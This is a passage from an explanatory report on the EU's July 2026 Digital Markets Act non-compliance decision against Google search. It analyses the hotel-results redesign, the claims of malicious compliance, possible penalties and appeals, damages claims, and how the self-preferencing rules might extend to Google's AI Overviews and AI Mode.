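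Höppner also sets a high standard for an equivalent opportunity. Rivals should be able to fill their units using their own data and matching technology, under their own brands, and Google shouldn't decide how many of them can compete. If Google can't accommodate them all without lowering the quality of its search engine, he concludes that it must stop favouring its own service, for example by removing the features that give it an advantage.

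Google could therefore quote Höppner, its critic, in its own defence. Their remaining disagreement is about whether a fair arrangement was possible. Höppner puts the burden of finding one on Google, which is consistent with Article 8(1)'s requirement that the gatekeeper demonstrate compliance.

The Commission left the method of compliance open in recital 713 of its July decision, and even the option of removal was narrower than Walker's statement suggests. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the preliminary findings described that option as removing any functions that go beyond those of a search engine. This would cover a calendar and filters, but not a link to a hotel. A price falls somewhere in between, because reporting one that appears on the hotel's website is ordinary search, while fetching it for chosen dates and showing it beside forty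 others looks much more like comparison.

### Does the law protect quality?

Article 8(1) requires measures that achieve the DMA's aims of fair treatment for businesses and markets that rivals can realistically enter. Convenient hotel searches aren't one of those aims, so Google can comply with a page that people like less. But a page so unpleasant that nobody used the rivals' listings wouldn't comply, because treating their listings equally would then do nothing to help them compete.

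Google is partly right to complain that the DMA contains no express proportionality test to limit the harm that compliance does to users. A gatekeeper can ask for a duty to be suspended only if exceptional circumstances mean that complying would endanger the economic viability of its business in the EU. It can get an exemption only on grounds of public health or public security. A slower hotel search would not justify a suspension or an exemption.

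The Digital Markets Act requires measures to be proportionate when the Commission specifies them itself. Under Article 8(3), a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to assess whether its planned measures would be effective, which can lead to a binding specification. The Commission may refuse the request, but a company unsure which features it was allowed to keep had a formal way to ask.

The DMA also has anti-circumvention rules, and one of them seems at first to prohibit what Google says it has done. Under Article 13(6), a gatekeeper must not "degrade the conditions or quality" of its core platform services, which include Google Search. Nick Fox told Foo that the September changes "degrade the user experience".

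But the ban protects only business users and end users "who avail themselves of the rights or choices" that the DMA gives them. It applies when a company punishes people for using a right. For example, Google would break this rule if it gave someone worse search results because she refused to let it combine her data across its services.

A traveller who searches for a hotel isn't exercising a right under Article 6(5), which gives her nothing to choose or refuse. She gets the new page simply because she is in the EEA. Booking.com can more plausibly claim to be exercising a right, namely equal treatment, but the redesign improved its position. Hotels lost some features, but Article 6(5) doesn't primarily protect them. The wording therefore probably doesn't cover the loss of live prices.

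Höppner reads Article 13(6) more broadly. He argues that a solution fails if it degrades the search engine in any way for rivals, users or other businesses. He adds that the loss need not be substantial, because recital 61 of the DMA uses that word when discussing quality but Article 13(6) doesn't.

Yet his broad reading doesn't support bringing back the old hotel unit, because he compares the new page with a search engine that never favoured its own service. Google's map and filters were part of the favouring, so removing them wouldn't count as a loss. He counts more advertising, higher advertising costs and duplicated content as degradation. He would have a stronger case if the redesign forced booking sites to buy more ads to stay visible.

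Article 13(4) is a better fit for a page that Google deliberately designed badly. It forbids any behaviour that undermines effective compliance, expressly including interface design, and it applies even if nobody is exercising a right. If Google made the booking sites' listings so slow or confusing that travellers gave up and clicked on Google's paid hotel listings, the design could breach this rule. Removing prices from the hotels' unit is harder to bring under it, because that weakens the booking sites' competitors, not the booking sites. If Google circumvented its duties through design, Article 13(7) would allow the Commission to open proceedings and specify the measures Google must take.

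Hotels may have a better chance under Article 6(12), which requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access for businesses that use the search engine. Google shows the supplier unit only when an aggregator unit appears, and nothing in Article 6(5) explains that condition. A hotel could argue that this condition is unfair. Google could answer that "access" means being able to appear in search at all, and that the hotel still has its ordinary link.

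Article 6(5) itself is similarly unclear. Its second sentence requires fair conditions for "such ranking", which Höppner takes to mean only the ranking of Google's services against similar ones. He notes that the German version has "the ranking" instead, and considers this imprecise. The German wording could support a broader duty of fairness that covers hotels. If it did, a layout that always put hotels below booking sites would itself be legally risky.

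### Three designs for one search

Suppose a traveller in Paris searches for "hotels Porto 9 to 12 October". Google could remove its hotel unit and change nothing else, keep the unit and let rivals fill it, or show ordinary links with prices from hotels and booking sites.

| Design | What the traveller sees | Who benefits | Remaining legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Google's unit | Ads and ordinary links, with no map, calendar or filters | Businesses that can afford ads, and Google, which sells them | Low for free results; paid hotel listings might still count as a comparison service |
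| Open the unit to rivals | A map, calendar and filters showing one booking site's hotels, with a choice of other sites | Travellers, and the booking sites that Google ranks first | Moderate; depends on entry conditions, the default site and whether Google's own service takes part |
| Plain links plus prices | Ordinary links to hotels and booking sites, some with a price | Hotels that sell directly, and travellers who want to compare direct prices | Low if any site can add a price; higher if Google groups the hotels or lets people filter them |

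Removing the unit is the clearest way to stop favouring it, but there is little sign that this helps the businesses the law is meant to help. In Google's 2024 test of plain links, hotels lost traffic and booking sites gained almost none. PPC Land expected that removing the features would give paid results a larger share of the commercially useful part of the page. Those ads also carry some legal risk, since the Commission found in July that a unit made of product ads was a comparison service. Google's paid hotel listings also show prices side by side, although they differ from its product ads.

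Opening the unit would restore most of what travellers have lost. Google could keep a calendar above the hotels and send the dates to whichever booking site was open. Höppner makes a similar proposal. He argues that if Google shares a query and its filters with its own comparison service, it must also share them with similar services so that they can return their own results. The September redesign already relies on live connections to flight comparison sites, so sending dates to another company shouldn't be technically difficult for flights. Hotel booking sites mostly send their prices in advance, so Google might need new connections for hotels.

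The problem of the eleven screens is also less serious than it first appears, because Article 6(5) prohibits Google from treating its own service more favourably than other booking sites but doesn't entitle every site to the same amount of space. Google could rank its own hotel service and all the others by the same criteria, and open the one that ranked first. If Booking.com usually came first and Google's service came fourth, a small site in ninth place would get few visitors, but Google wouldn't be favouring itself. Google could also avoid the question by leaving its own service out.

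Höppner's standard is stricter, since he objects to Google limiting how many rivals can compete and to rivals only sending data for Google to arrange. In July, the Commission also objected to Google requiring rivals to become its partners without justification. A unit that each booking site ran under its own name would address many of these objections, but other companies' software would then run on Google's results page. That could slow the page and raise privacy questions, and Article 8(1) requires compliance measures to respect data protection law. These difficulties make this design the hardest of the three to build.

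The plain page with prices is the most direct test of Walker's claim, because it shows room prices without a calendar or filters. Google already offers something similar in its 2024 expanded links, which can show prices and which Franck and Hartl considered lawful. The DMA therefore doesn't seem to forbid Google from showing prices.

Live prices for particular dates are more difficult. If the traveller typed the dates into her search, Google could pass them to each hotel and show its price beside its link. This would help her a good deal, and help a small hotel in Porto compete with the booking sites that list it. Under the Commission's test, the lack of filters would count in Google's favour. But Google would need data from the hotels, since crawling alone wouldn't find a price for every night, and the Commission might decide that Google was drawing on a selected pool of suppliers. Under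 Höppner's broader test, Google would risk running a separate service as soon as it grouped the hotels in a block with pictures.

The Next Web says that if the booking site gets the prominent place, the hotel pays a commission to reach a customer "who was already looking for it". This is true of someone who searches for the hotel by name. But someone who searches for "hotels Porto" hasn't chosen a hotel yet, so a booking site that introduces her to one has earned some of its commission.

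The September redesign combines parts of all three designs. Google removed its own unit, gave booking sites a simpler one, and listed hotels without live prices. Each part has a plausible legal reason, but together they leave travellers without a calendar or live hotel prices. Opening the unit could have kept the calendar, and links with prices might have kept the live hotel prices.

### Malicious compliance

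Some critics think Google made the page worse on purpose. Washenko (2026) opened *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* with a joke inviting Europeans to look up "malicious compliance" on the rival search engine DuckDuckGo. The phrase means obeying an order in a way intended to make the order fail or look foolish. Complainants had distrusted Google's designs for some time. In early 2026, BDZV, a German newspaper association that Höppner has represented, called Google's proposed changes non-compliant and partial in *Two Years of Non-Compliance with the DMA*.

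The law accounts for part of the loss, because Google's old unit combined useful tools with unequal treatment, and any lawful design had to change that. A worse page therefore isn't enough to prove the charge. The September page should be compared with the best page Google could lawfully have built. As an invented example, suppose 80% of travellers found a suitable room on the old page, 77% would have found one on the best lawful page, and 70% find one on the September page. The law would then account for three percentage points of the loss and Google's design for the other seven. Nobody has published real figures.

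Without such figures, the features themselves give some clues:

- **Map, calendar and filters:** The Commission's finding on hotels rested heavily on these, so Google had to remove them or open them to rivals. It had a clear legal reason to act, though not to choose removal.
- **Live prices in the supplier unit:** The law is uncertain here, and a cautious company might remove them to be safe.
- **The supplier unit's dependence on the aggregator unit:** Article 6(5) doesn't require this, and Google has given no reason for it.

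The live prices are the most revealing of these because Google seems to have changed its mind about them. The plan Reuters reported in February 2026 included live data from hotels' own feeds, but by September the live prices were gone. The Commission or the booking sites may have objected to the earlier version, Google may not have had it ready in time, or Google may have decided that a poorer page would make its argument against the law more persuasive.

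There are reasons to doubt that last explanation. Google makes money from hotel searches, and a traveller who finds its results useless may start with Booking.com next time. The Commission also described the changes Google was testing in July as substantial progress, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought they were sabotage. But Google kept its paid hotel listings, so it may lose less from a poor page than the hotels do. Few people are likely to stop using Google altogether because one kind of search has become slower.

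The Commission can find out much more easily than outsiders, because Article 21 of the Digital Markets Act allows it to demand data, algorithms and information about testing. Google's records should show which designs it tried, how travellers responded and why it rejected the designs it didn't use. If Google dropped live hotel prices after the Commission warned that they would create a new comparison service, the loss was hard to avoid. If travellers did better with the prices and nobody objected, but Google removed them anyway, the charge of malicious compliance would be much stronger.

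Google's motive would matter less to the legal case than to its reputation, because Article 13(4) applies to behaviour that undermines compliance. Google could breach it with a clumsy design made in good faith. A deliberately unpleasant page might not breach it if the page treated all hotel comparison services equally.

Outsiders can at least watch whether the layout stays as sparse once the pressure of the deadline has passed, as The Next Web suggests. If Google restored live prices to hotels' listings while the law and the Commission's interpretation stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the DMA had required Google to remove the prices.

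## Does the redesign end the breach, and what can happen next?

The September redesign probably ended much of the breach in hotel results, because Google removed its own unit and gave rival booking sites a prominent one. It probably did less to end it in shopping advertisements, sports and local searches, where Google had changed little by late September. The European Commission doesn't appear to have issued a public verdict on the finished page or imposed daily penalties.

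### The Commission's view in July

When it announced the fine on 23 July, the European Commission said that the changes Google was testing to free results, such as shopping, hotels and flights, were "substantial progress towards compliance", and that it would monitor how Google put them into practice. It was still assessing Google's changes to shopping advertisements and to content services such as sports.

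This was encouraging for Google, but it wasn't approval. The Commission was describing tests, almost seven weeks before Google released the final page. Google could still change details that matter a great deal to rivals, such as which sites qualify for the aggregator unit and which one opens first.

The decision is less encouraging than the announcement. As PPC Land points out, the Commission judged only the page Google was actually using, so even a good test couldn't have ended the breach until Google released the new page to everyone.

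The Commission's comments also leave out several of the nine services in the decision. The table compares them with what Google had changed by late September.

| Service | The Commission's view in July | Google's changes by late September |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, flights and free product listings | Substantial progress | New aggregator and supplier units |
| Trains | Not mentioned by name | The same new units |
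| Local places | Not mentioned by name | New units announced, with no launch date |
| Google Maps | Not mentioned by name | In at least one hotel search, the map no longer opened Google Maps |
| Shopping advertisements | Still under assessment | Google's paid box still on the page |
| Sports | Still under assessment | Google's own pane, sometimes with a row of links to other sites |
| Translation | Probably under assessment as a content service | Google's own tool, sometimes with a row of links |
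| Games | Probably under assessment as a content service | No known change |

The clearest gap is in local searches. The Commission ordered Google to end the breach for local places within 60 days, the same deadline as for hotels. The local breach probably continued past that deadline unless Google launched its promised local units within two weeks of the redesign or cut back its own local results in some other way.

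Games may be another gap. If Google still offers a ready-to-play solitaire game and gives other game sites only ordinary links, nothing seems to have changed.

### The deadline

The deadline was 21 September 2026 at the earliest, but the decision doesn't include the date the Commission notified Google. If the Commission notified Google on 27 July, the deadline was 25 September.

According to PPC Land, whichever method of complying Google chose, it also had to add measures to stop the breach from happening again.

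The Digital Markets Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether Google's redesign ends the breach. For the investigation itself, Article 29(2) sets only a loose target of 12 months from opening to decision. In March 2026, the complainants said in a letter published by BDZV that the Commission was already about 12 months late. By July, it was 16 months late.

*Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports no public reaction from the Commission by 30 September, and there has been no sign of a verdict, new proceedings or a penalty since then. This is fairly weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the Commission holds most of its talks with gatekeepers in private. The silence could last a long time. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission monitored Google's remedy for years after the 2017 fine without imposing a daily penalty.

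Checking compliance is also slow. ComplexDiscovery's *Google's €890 Million DMA Penalty Package Starts a 60-Day Compliance Clock* notes that anyone can read a rewritten contract clause, but investigators have to reconstruct past ranking from technical and operational records. A screenshot can show that Expedia came first in one search for hotels in Paris, but the Commission would need records of a great many searches to find out whether Google ranks booking sites fairly.

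### Complaints that the breach continues

The most specific complaint came from the Initiative for Neutral Search, a coalition of more than 150 companies, associations and civil society groups that the Berlin organisation iconomy coordinates. On 26 September, the coalition recorded Google's results for several searches and compared them with examples from the Commission's decision. It published the comparison two days later, and Januschewsky summarises it.

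In August 2024, a search for "things to do in Brussels" produced Google's own carousel of travel advertisements at the top of the page. The Initiative found the carousel still there in September 2026. Januschewsky, a communications consultant, posted his own screenshot, dated 30 September, that also showed the advertisements.

The Initiative reported two other kinds of result:

- **Products:** Google's paid shopping box still appeared, and no competing comparison site could get an equivalent format.
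- **Sports, translation, weather and finance:** Google still answered in its own highlighted panels, above other companies' sites.

Felix Styma, the Initiative's coordinator, said expectations had been modest given Google's history, but it was still striking to see the disputed practices after the deadline. Google doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the comparison.

The coalition includes companies that compete with Google, and it says it documented only a handful of panels. But its screenshots are easy to check, and Januschewsky's screenshot matches them. A smaller problem is that, if the Commission notified Google on 28 July or later, Google still had time to comply when the Initiative took its screenshots.

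The shopping box is the complaint's best example, because the July decision expressly covers it. The complaint depends on whether rivals really can't get an equivalent format. Google's rules for who may advertise in the box could settle that, but a screenshot can't.

The travel advertisements are harder to judge. They don't appear by name in the list of nine services, although a search for things to do is close to the local searches it covers. Google could argue that it is simply selling advertising space. But if the carousel lets people compare tours from several sellers, with pictures and prices, the Commission's reasoning about product advertisements would probably apply too.

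The July decision doesn't cover the weather and finance panels, so they aren't evidence that the breach continues. It does cover sports and translation, where the row of small links to other sites is unlikely to count as equal prominence.

Januschewsky thinks that Google kept favouring itself where this earns money and made a show of removing features where it could blame the EU for a worse search engine. The shopping box, the travel carousel and the paid hotel listings fit his theory, but Google also kept its sports and translation panels, which presumably earn much less. Some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The Commission had told Google in July that it was still assessing shopping advertisements and content services, so Google may have waited for an answer. This wouldn't excuse the delay, because the order made no exception for services still under discussion.

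Booking sites weren't fully satisfied either, even though they gained the most space. EU Travel Tech, an association of travel technology companies, said Google's changes left essential questions open, according to an MLex report that Januschewsky cites. Rail, airline and hotel groups, which feared losing out to intermediaries, had written in their *Joint Industry Statement* of 23 July that the central issue, "how compliance will work in practice", remained unresolved. Article 6(5) gives the Commission a much firmer basis for acting on complaints from booking sites than from these groups.

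### Daily penalties

If Google hasn't complied, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which are charges for each day the breach continues. The ceiling is 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. On Alphabet's 2025 figures:

- Turnover for the year: about €356.5 billion
- Average turnover per day: €356.5 billion ÷ 365 = about €977 million
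- Maximum penalty per day: 5% of €977 million = about €49 million

Ten days at the maximum would cost Google more than the whole €460 million fine.

Some reports, including Law Society Gazette's *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches* (2026), give the ceiling as 5% of total worldwide turnover. The wording comes from the Commission's announcement, which omits the word "daily". At the maximum rate, Google would owe 5% of a year's turnover, about €17.8 billion, after a full year.

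The Commission has to adopt a further decision to impose the penalties. They are meant to make a company comply, so the Digital Markets Act allows the Commission to set a lower final amount once the company has complied.

A slow decision wouldn't necessarily save Google money. According to PPC Land, the July decision exposes Google to penalties from the deadline until it complies. For the 75 days between 21 September and 5 December, the maximum penalty would be about €3.7 billion. The Commission is very unlikely to go that high, since the July fine was about 1.3% of the maximum. The same share of the daily ceiling would be about €630,000 a day, or €47 million for the 75 days. Google could easily afford that, so the threat of a daily penalty depends mostly on how far above that level the Commission is willing to go.

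The Commission has used such penalties before under ordinary competition law. In July 2006, it fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day, for failing to provide technical information that it had ordered the company in March 2004 to share with competitors. That penalty came more than two years after the order, which suggests that Google's case could also take a while.

### A repeat breach

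The Commission could also open a new investigation. If it found the same or a similar breach in Google Search within eight years, the maximum fine would rise from 10% to 20% of worldwide turnover, or about €71 billion based on 2025 figures.

Google received two non-compliance decisions on 23 July, one for Search and one for its app store. Under Article 18, three such decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years allow the Commission to investigate it for systematic non-compliance. The third need not concern search results. If the Commission found systematic non-compliance, and also found that Google had maintained or strengthened its position as a gatekeeper, it could impose remedies on the company's conduct or structure, in principle including the sale of part of the business.

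The Commission's orders of 16 July on search data and Android don't count towards the three. Such orders specify how a company should carry out a duty but don't assess whether it has complied, so they carry no fines (European Commission, 2026).

### Has Google appealed?

It isn't clear whether Google has appealed against the July decision on search results. The Commission said on the day of the fine that Google could appeal, and PPC Land reported that the company was considering it.

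Google went to court in late September over the other two orders. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was appealing the decisions on sharing search history and on Android security. A headline from that week about Google challenging an EU ruling on search is therefore probably about the order on search history.

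The September reports are weak evidence about the decision on search results, because Google still had time to challenge it. A company has two months from notification to bring a case, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. For the decision of 23 July, the deadline was early October at the earliest. Google challenged the orders of 16 July about 75 days after the Commission adopted them. If it took equally long over the search decision, it would have filed around 6 October.

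The deadline for challenging the decision directly has almost certainly passed, so Google has either filed a case or lost that chance. The court publishes a notice of each new case in the EU's Official Journal, which should show whether Google filed one.

An appeal wouldn't have let Google keep the old page while the case was pending. Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision remains binding until a court annuls or suspends it. Otherwise, a company could continue a breach for years by filing a case.

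Google can ask the court to suspend a decision, but it has to do so in a separate request. It made one for the search-data order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). To succeed, a company generally has to show that it has a serious case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court also weighs the other interests involved. In February 2024, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the DMA designation of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because the company hadn't shown that the matter was urgent.

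Google would find it hard to meet this standard for its results page. It released the redesign before the deadline, so it would have to explain why going back to the old design had become urgent. Lost advertising revenue usually isn't irreparable, because money can make up for it. The harm to travellers and hotels might help Google when the court weighed the competing interests, but booking sites would argue that suspension harmed them.

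PPC Land reports that the fine was due three months after notification, which would be 23 October if the Commission notified Google on the day of the decision. An appeal doesn't move that date, but Google may provide a financial guarantee instead of a final payment. After the due date, interest runs at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main refinancing rate. If the bank's rate were 2%, the interest on €460 million would be about €25 million a year, or €69,000 a day. Paying late would cost Google far less than the maximum penalty for delaying compliance.

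### Damages claims

Businesses that believe Google harmed them can sue in national courts, whatever the Commission does next. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that comparison-shopping companies from Germany to Sweden had won hundreds of millions from Google by July. In November 2025, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the price comparison site Idealo about €465 million. A Stockholm court later ruled for Klarna, which owns PriceRunner, and PPC Land puts Google's loss in that case at £950 million.

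Those cases concern the older dispute over Google Shopping, under competition law. They show that national judges are willing to award large sums. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet won damages based on the July decision, which is unsurprising because such cases usually take years.

The July decision should help claimants prove part of their case. National courts cannot contradict a Commission decision under the DMA, so a booking site suing Google could use the July decision to show that Google broke Article 6(5) from 7 March 2024. If Google has appealed, a national court might wait for the outcome.

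Proving the loss would be much harder. Because the Commission didn't measure the harm, claimants would have to estimate how many visitors they would have had if Google had treated them equally.

Suppose a booking site gets a million visits a year from Google and earns €0.50 from each. If equal treatment would have brought it 20% more visits, it lost €100,000 a year, or about €233,000 over the 28 months before the decision. If equal treatment would have brought only 5% more, it lost about €58,000 over the same period. Even if the two sides agreed on every fact about Google's page, their damages estimates could differ by a factor of four.

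If a booking site's traffic from the EEA rises sharply after the September redesign but its traffic from Britain doesn't, the site could argue that the difference is evidence of how much traffic it had been missing. Google could reply that the new page gives booking sites more than the law requires. A small rise would help Google, because it would suggest that the site had been missing little.

A hotel would have a weaker claim than a booking site, because Article 6(5) protects services similar to Google's own. Many hotels also benefited from the old unit, so they would struggle to show that Google had harmed them by favouring it.

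### The dispute with Washington

The US government also objected to the July fines. *EU fines Google 890 million Euros* (The New Indian Express, 2026), an AFP news agency story, reports that Washington accused the EU of unfairly targeting American companies and that the fines risked increasing tensions.

President Donald Trump had already threatened a trade investigation in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a separate case about advertising technology. He referred to Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which lets the government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

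It isn't clear whether the July fines led to such an investigation. New US tariffs on European goods wouldn't by themselves show that they did. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890 million fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that Washington was already preparing new tariffs when the Commission announced the fines. The existing tariffs were about to expire, so the United States had other reasons to act.

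American pressure can't cancel the July decision, which only the Commission or the EU courts can undo. It could have more influence on daily penalties, because the Commission can choose whether and when to impose them and how high to set them. Outsiders would find this influence very hard to detect, because if the Commission never penalises Google, it may have concluded that the new page complies, preferred to keep negotiating, or wanted to avoid a trade dispute. A published assessment of all nine services would make it much easier to tell these explanations apart.

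## What does the decision mean for Google's AI answers?

The reasoning in the July decision probably covers some of Google's AI answers, although the decision makes no finding about them. An answer that describes a few hotels and links to their websites is much like an ordinary search result. An answer that contains Google's own hotel listings, or lets people narrow offers by date and price, is closer to the hotel unit the Commission found unlawful.

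Google gives AI answers in two places, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the links. A Munich court described them as a format in which generative AI summarises representative search results (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). AI Mode is a conversational search page where people can ask follow-up questions.

Google's AI answers can send customers to particular businesses. In a Berlin trademark case, AI Overviews described which sellers offered imitations of branded perfumes and linked to those sellers' websites, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. For some searches, Google also showed perfume advertisements directly above the generated text, according to the court's judgment, LG Berlin II (2026).

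An AI summary can rank businesses without numbering them, because naming one first or describing it at length gives it an advantage. The DMA's definition of ranking is broad enough to include this.

### What the Commission has said

In its announcement of 23 July, the European Commission took note of Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and said that talks would continue. It didn't describe the proposals or give a timetable. PPC Land cites reports from May that the Commission was worried that Google's use of its own language model to write the most prominent item on the page might be a new form of self-preferencing.

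The European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026) treats the announcement as confirmation that the principles will apply to AI answers. The Commission did not go that far. Google's proposals suggest it expects to have to change something, but it could have made them to avoid a second case without conceding that the law requires them.

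### Is an AI answer a distinct service?

A traveller might ask Google for a quiet hotel in Lisbon under €150 a night and get an AI answer recommending three. Article 6(5) restricts how prominently Google shows this answer only if the answer is a service distinct from the search engine, which is the first condition of the Commission's test.

Google's best support comes from the Frankfurt Regional Court. On 10 September 2025, the court refused an injunction to plastic surgeons who had complained about an AI Overview on penis enlargement, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The surgeons mainly argued that the overview misdescribed the operation, but also claimed a breach of Article 6(5). The court held that the overview was a search result and not a separate product, because Google had generated it from websites in its index in response to a query.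 It added that the overview didn't direct patients to a competing medical provider that worked with Google.

This ruling is a weak precedent for hotels. The court decided the case in urgent proceedings within six weeks and called the surgeons' DMA arguments "disappointingly shallow". The ruling also came ten months before the Commission's July decision, which treated several kinds of search result as services too.

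The surgeons were also in much the same position as the Hotel Amigo. Google doesn't perform operations, so they would have struggled to show that their service was similar to Google's even if the court had called the overview a separate product. Booking.com would have a better case. In heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the lawyer Jens Ferner reads the ruling as protecting summaries that relate to the query and don't displace outside services. A hotel recommendation might well displace a booking site.

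The Commission's test gives different results for different AI answers. A paragraph about three hotels gives a traveller nothing to filter. In AI Mode, however, she could reply "only the ones with breakfast" and get a new list. That reply would narrow the list much as the buttons above the old hotel unit did, and the Commission counted those buttons as filters. But people have always refined searches by typing more words, so this alone probably wouldn't make AI Mode a comparison service. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the answer also showed current prices for her dates.

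The source of the information also matters. An overview based on crawled web pages avoids the problem that Google's sports pane had with licensed data. If Google built the answer from data supplied by selected hotels and partners, the Commission could object on the ground of sourcing. A language model can also recommend a hotel using only what it learned in training, and it is hard to see how that counts as searching the web.

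| Answer to the hotel question | Distinct service? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that names hotels and links to their websites | Probably not | It has no comparison tools and comes from crawled pages |
| Text with Google's own hotel listings or map inside it | Probably yes, at least for the listings or map | They do the same job as the old hotel unit |
| A conversation that narrows hotels by date and current price | Probably yes | Follow-up questions work as filters on commercial terms |

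When an AI answer contains listings, the Commission wouldn't need to show that the generated text is a service. Google's lodging service and Google Maps are already among the nine services in the decision, and the order forbids conduct with an equivalent effect. If Google moved its old hotel unit into an AI Overview, it would be hard to argue that the surrounding text made the unit lawful.

A separate Commission order on search data, adopted a week before the July decision, makes the argument about plain text harder for both sides. The Commission held in that order that AI chatbots with search functions are search engines under the same legal definition, according to PPC Land. It also described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "access points" to Google Search. Google could reply that if ChatGPT acts as a search engine when it looks up hotels in Lisbon, AI Mode must too.

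The Commission also said that a search engine can be part of a broader service, so the search part of AI Mode could count as ordinary search even if a booking tool attached to it does not.

Google also has a consistency problem. It told the Commission that chatbots aren't search engines, partly because people use them for a different purpose. In the self-preferencing case, it argued that a service is separate if it has a different purpose. If both arguments were right, AI Mode would look like a separate service whenever people used it like a chatbot.

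Other German rulings have dealt with whose words an AI answer contains. The Berlin court found that users see the AI texts as a search and information format, while Germany's media regulator called AI summaries the provider's own content, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*. Neither finding settles the DMA question. The DMA expressly counts direct answers as results, so a false sentence about a hotel can legally be a search result and Google can still be responsible for it.

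### Which services are similar?

Booking.com and Expedia are the clearest candidates, because they help people choose between hotels. Under the Commission's broad reading of "similar", it might not matter much that Google's AI answer is a paragraph and a booking site offers a list with filters. Google could argue that a short recommendation only helps someone begin a search, whereas a booking site lets them compare hundreds of rooms and pay for one. That argument gets weaker as the answer includes more offers and prices.

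A travel magazine's article on the best small hotels in Lisbon may be even closer to the AI answer, since both recommend a few places and explain why. The European Publishers Council makes a related argument about journalism, saying that AI Overviews and AI Mode rely on publishers' work and then keep readers inside Google. The Frankfurt court also accepted that users who see an overview first are less inclined to click on the results below it.

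But losing readers doesn't prove self-preferencing. Article 6(5) would help the magazine only if Google's answer were a distinct service similar to the magazine's. Publishers also want control over how Google uses their articles. The Commission is examining that issue under ordinary competition law, in an investigation it opened in December 2025. It has since asked publishers whether they plan to use Google's new AI opt-out, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

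ChatGPT and other chatbots do nearly the same job as AI Mode, but to benefit from Article 6(5), a rival service must also appear in Google's results. Google can link to a chatbot's website, as it links to game sites, but a search for Lisbon hotels is unlikely to produce such a link. Chatbot companies might therefore get little from Article 6(5).

Individual hotels have the weakest claim, as they did with the old hotel unit, because they don't compare hotels.

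### Equal prominence in generated text

Equal prominence is fairly easy to picture when each service has its own box, but harder in generated text. An AI answer can name only one service first and usually recommends only a few, so Google can't mention every booking site without making the answer useless.

The simplest approach would be to choose the businesses and links in the text by the same criteria, with no preference for Google's own services. A price-comparison link, for example, would go to whichever comparison service ranked highest for that search. This would work if the answer were itself a search result, but it wouldn't be enough if the answer were a distinct service, because Google's summary would still appear above everyone else's.

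In that case, Google could let booking sites supply their own recommendations, much as the aggregator unit lets a traveller switch from one site's hotels to another's. A traveller might see Expedia's suggestions and then Booking.com's, each under the company's name. This would be closer to equal treatment, but Google would still decide whose answer opened first, and the traveller would lose the convenience of one answer drawn from many sources.

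The Commission objected in July to turning rivals into Google's suppliers, so it would be less likely to be satisfied if Google required booking sites to send data for its own model to summarise. Even if a footnote credited Expedia, Expedia's data would still be helping Google recommend hotels.

Google could also stop recommending hotels in AI answers and show only links for hotel searches. That would remove the legal problem, but travellers who find the summaries useful would lose them.

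Any of these approaches would be hard to check. Google told the Frankfurt court that the disputed overview had appeared only once, so a regulator can't rely on one screenshot and would have to run many searches repeatedly. Suppose Google's hotel service appeared in 600 of 1,000 answers and Booking.com in 100. The regulator would then have reason to examine how Google chose them, but the difference wouldn't prove favouritism, because Google's service might have been more relevant to those searches.

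### The orders on search data and Android

On 16 July 2026, a week before the fine, the Commission adopted two orders that could help rivals build better AI services. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026) describes both. Neither order regulates the content of Google's AI answers about hotels.

The first order concerns Article 6(11), which requires Google to share anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. Search engines use such data to learn which pages satisfy which queries. Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the exact same words over 13 months. This rule removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. PPC Land reports that only one company had licensed the dataset, and that it had acquired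 only a small sample.

Under the new order, Google must anonymise and share the kinds of data it uses to improve its own search engine. Providers of AI chatbots with search functions can apply for access. The data will cover AI Overviews and the first query in each AI Mode session. The Commission left the arrangements for Gemini, Google's chatbot, to further talks.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains how Google must protect the people who typed the queries:

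- Google removes account names, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily connect one person's searches.
- It removes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses.
- It groups the rest so that each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others.

A query such as "quiet hotel Lisbon cot" could remain in the data after this process even if few people had typed it, because its words are common. Google's old method would probably have removed it. Recipients must pass an independent audit before they get any data and at least once a year afterwards. They may not try to identify users, train general-purpose AI models on the data or systematically copy Google's results. Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 and can charge recipients the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return.

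The second order opens Android functions to rival AI assistants. Users will be able to call their preferred assistant by voice, as they now can with "Hey Google", and have it do things in other apps, such as book a taxi. These changes are due from July 2027.

### Google's appeals

Google announced on 29 September that it had challenged both orders at the EU's General Court. According to Schwartz, Oliver Bethell said the orders would force Google to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" and weaken security on Android. Nick Fox argued that people ask a search engine things they wouldn't ask a spouse or doctor, and that hackers could obtain the queries once they left Google's data centres. Google also says Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

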